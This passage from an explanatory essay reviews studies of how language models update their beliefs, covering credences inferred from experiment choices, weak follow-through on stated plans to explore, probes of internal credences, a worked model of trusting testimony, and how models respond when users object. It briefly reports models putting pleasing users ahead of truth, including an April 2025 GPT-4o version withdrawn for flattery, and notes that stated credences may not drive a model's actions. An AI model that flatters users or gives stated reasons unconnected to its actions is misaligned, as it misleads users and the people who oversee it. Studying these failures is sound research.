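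Akke and colleagues estimated the models' credences a second time, from only the models' choices of experiments. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.76, and both showed over-reaction, so it is unlikely that the models over-reacted only in what they wrote. But in 35% of batches, a model left out an option that the judge thought it rated highest. That could be reasonable if the model already had enough evidence about that option to make testing others more useful.

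The models were worse at acting on their plans to explore. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning and usually included something from those plans, but they kept choosing experiments close to ones they had already seen. The strength of a model's stated intention to explore had a weak connection with one of the three measures of how much it explored, and no detectable connection with the other two.

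Tsvilodub and colleagues instead trained simple statistical tools to read a model's credences about the user from its internal activity. Changing those internal credences changed the model's recommendations to some extent. But how closely the credences matched the Bayesian assistant's didn't predict how closely the recommendations matched. A model that passes a test on its stated credences may therefore still act on something other than those credences.

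### Models that listen to someone else

None of these experiments involved a speaker trying to tell the tested model something, except perhaps the debates, where both sides were copies of one model. The flight user came closest, but he revealed his preferences only through his choices. Cheng and You did test a listener, the small Llama model that was given DeepSeek-R1's arguments. Anyone who knew which side DeepSeek-R1 was arguing for could have predicted which way Llama's rating would move on average.

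*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives a standard for a simpler kind of testimony, in which a source states the probability of an event. Suppose the source says that a coin has a 0.8 chance of landing heads, and the listener is 0.75 confident that the source is right. If the source is wrong, its statement is uninformative, and she would put the chance of heads at 0.5. Her overall estimate should therefore be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.725.

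She should then use the tosses to judge the source as well as the coin. Her trust in the source should rise from 0.75 to 0.83 if the first toss is heads and fall to 0.55 if it is tails. A more gullible listener would adopt 0.8 and stay there however the coin landed, so her slope would be exactly zero.

A user who doesn't like a model's answer may also say that it is wrong, and the model may then give way. He et al. cite earlier work in which models put pleasing the user, or agreeing with a group, ahead of the truth. They also briefly tested the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. Its slopes, 0.016 for forecasting and 0.070 for r/ChangeMyView, were close to those of the version that followed. But the experiment had no user for it to please, so this provides little evidence about whether it would give way to one.

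A model can be right to give way when a user objects, because an objection can be good evidence. Suppose a model is 0.8 confident in an answer, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An objection should lower its confidence to 0.4, and no objection should raise it to 0.9. The chance of an objection is 0.2, so the expected change in confidence is zero.

A model whose confidence dropped to 0.4 after objections but stayed at 0.8 otherwise would have an average confidence of 0.72. Anyone could predict that showing a user an answer would, on average, lower its confidence. The model would make the same mistake as the buyer who ignored the arguer's silence, but in the opposite direction.

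If a researcher objects to every answer as part of an experiment, she can predict that a model that yields to objections will become less confident in its answers. But the model's response may be reasonable if it hasn't been told about the plan, as with the coin that decided which candidate an AI would support. A better experiment would tell the model how often users object to right and wrong answers, have users object at those rates, and record the model's credence whether or not the user objected.
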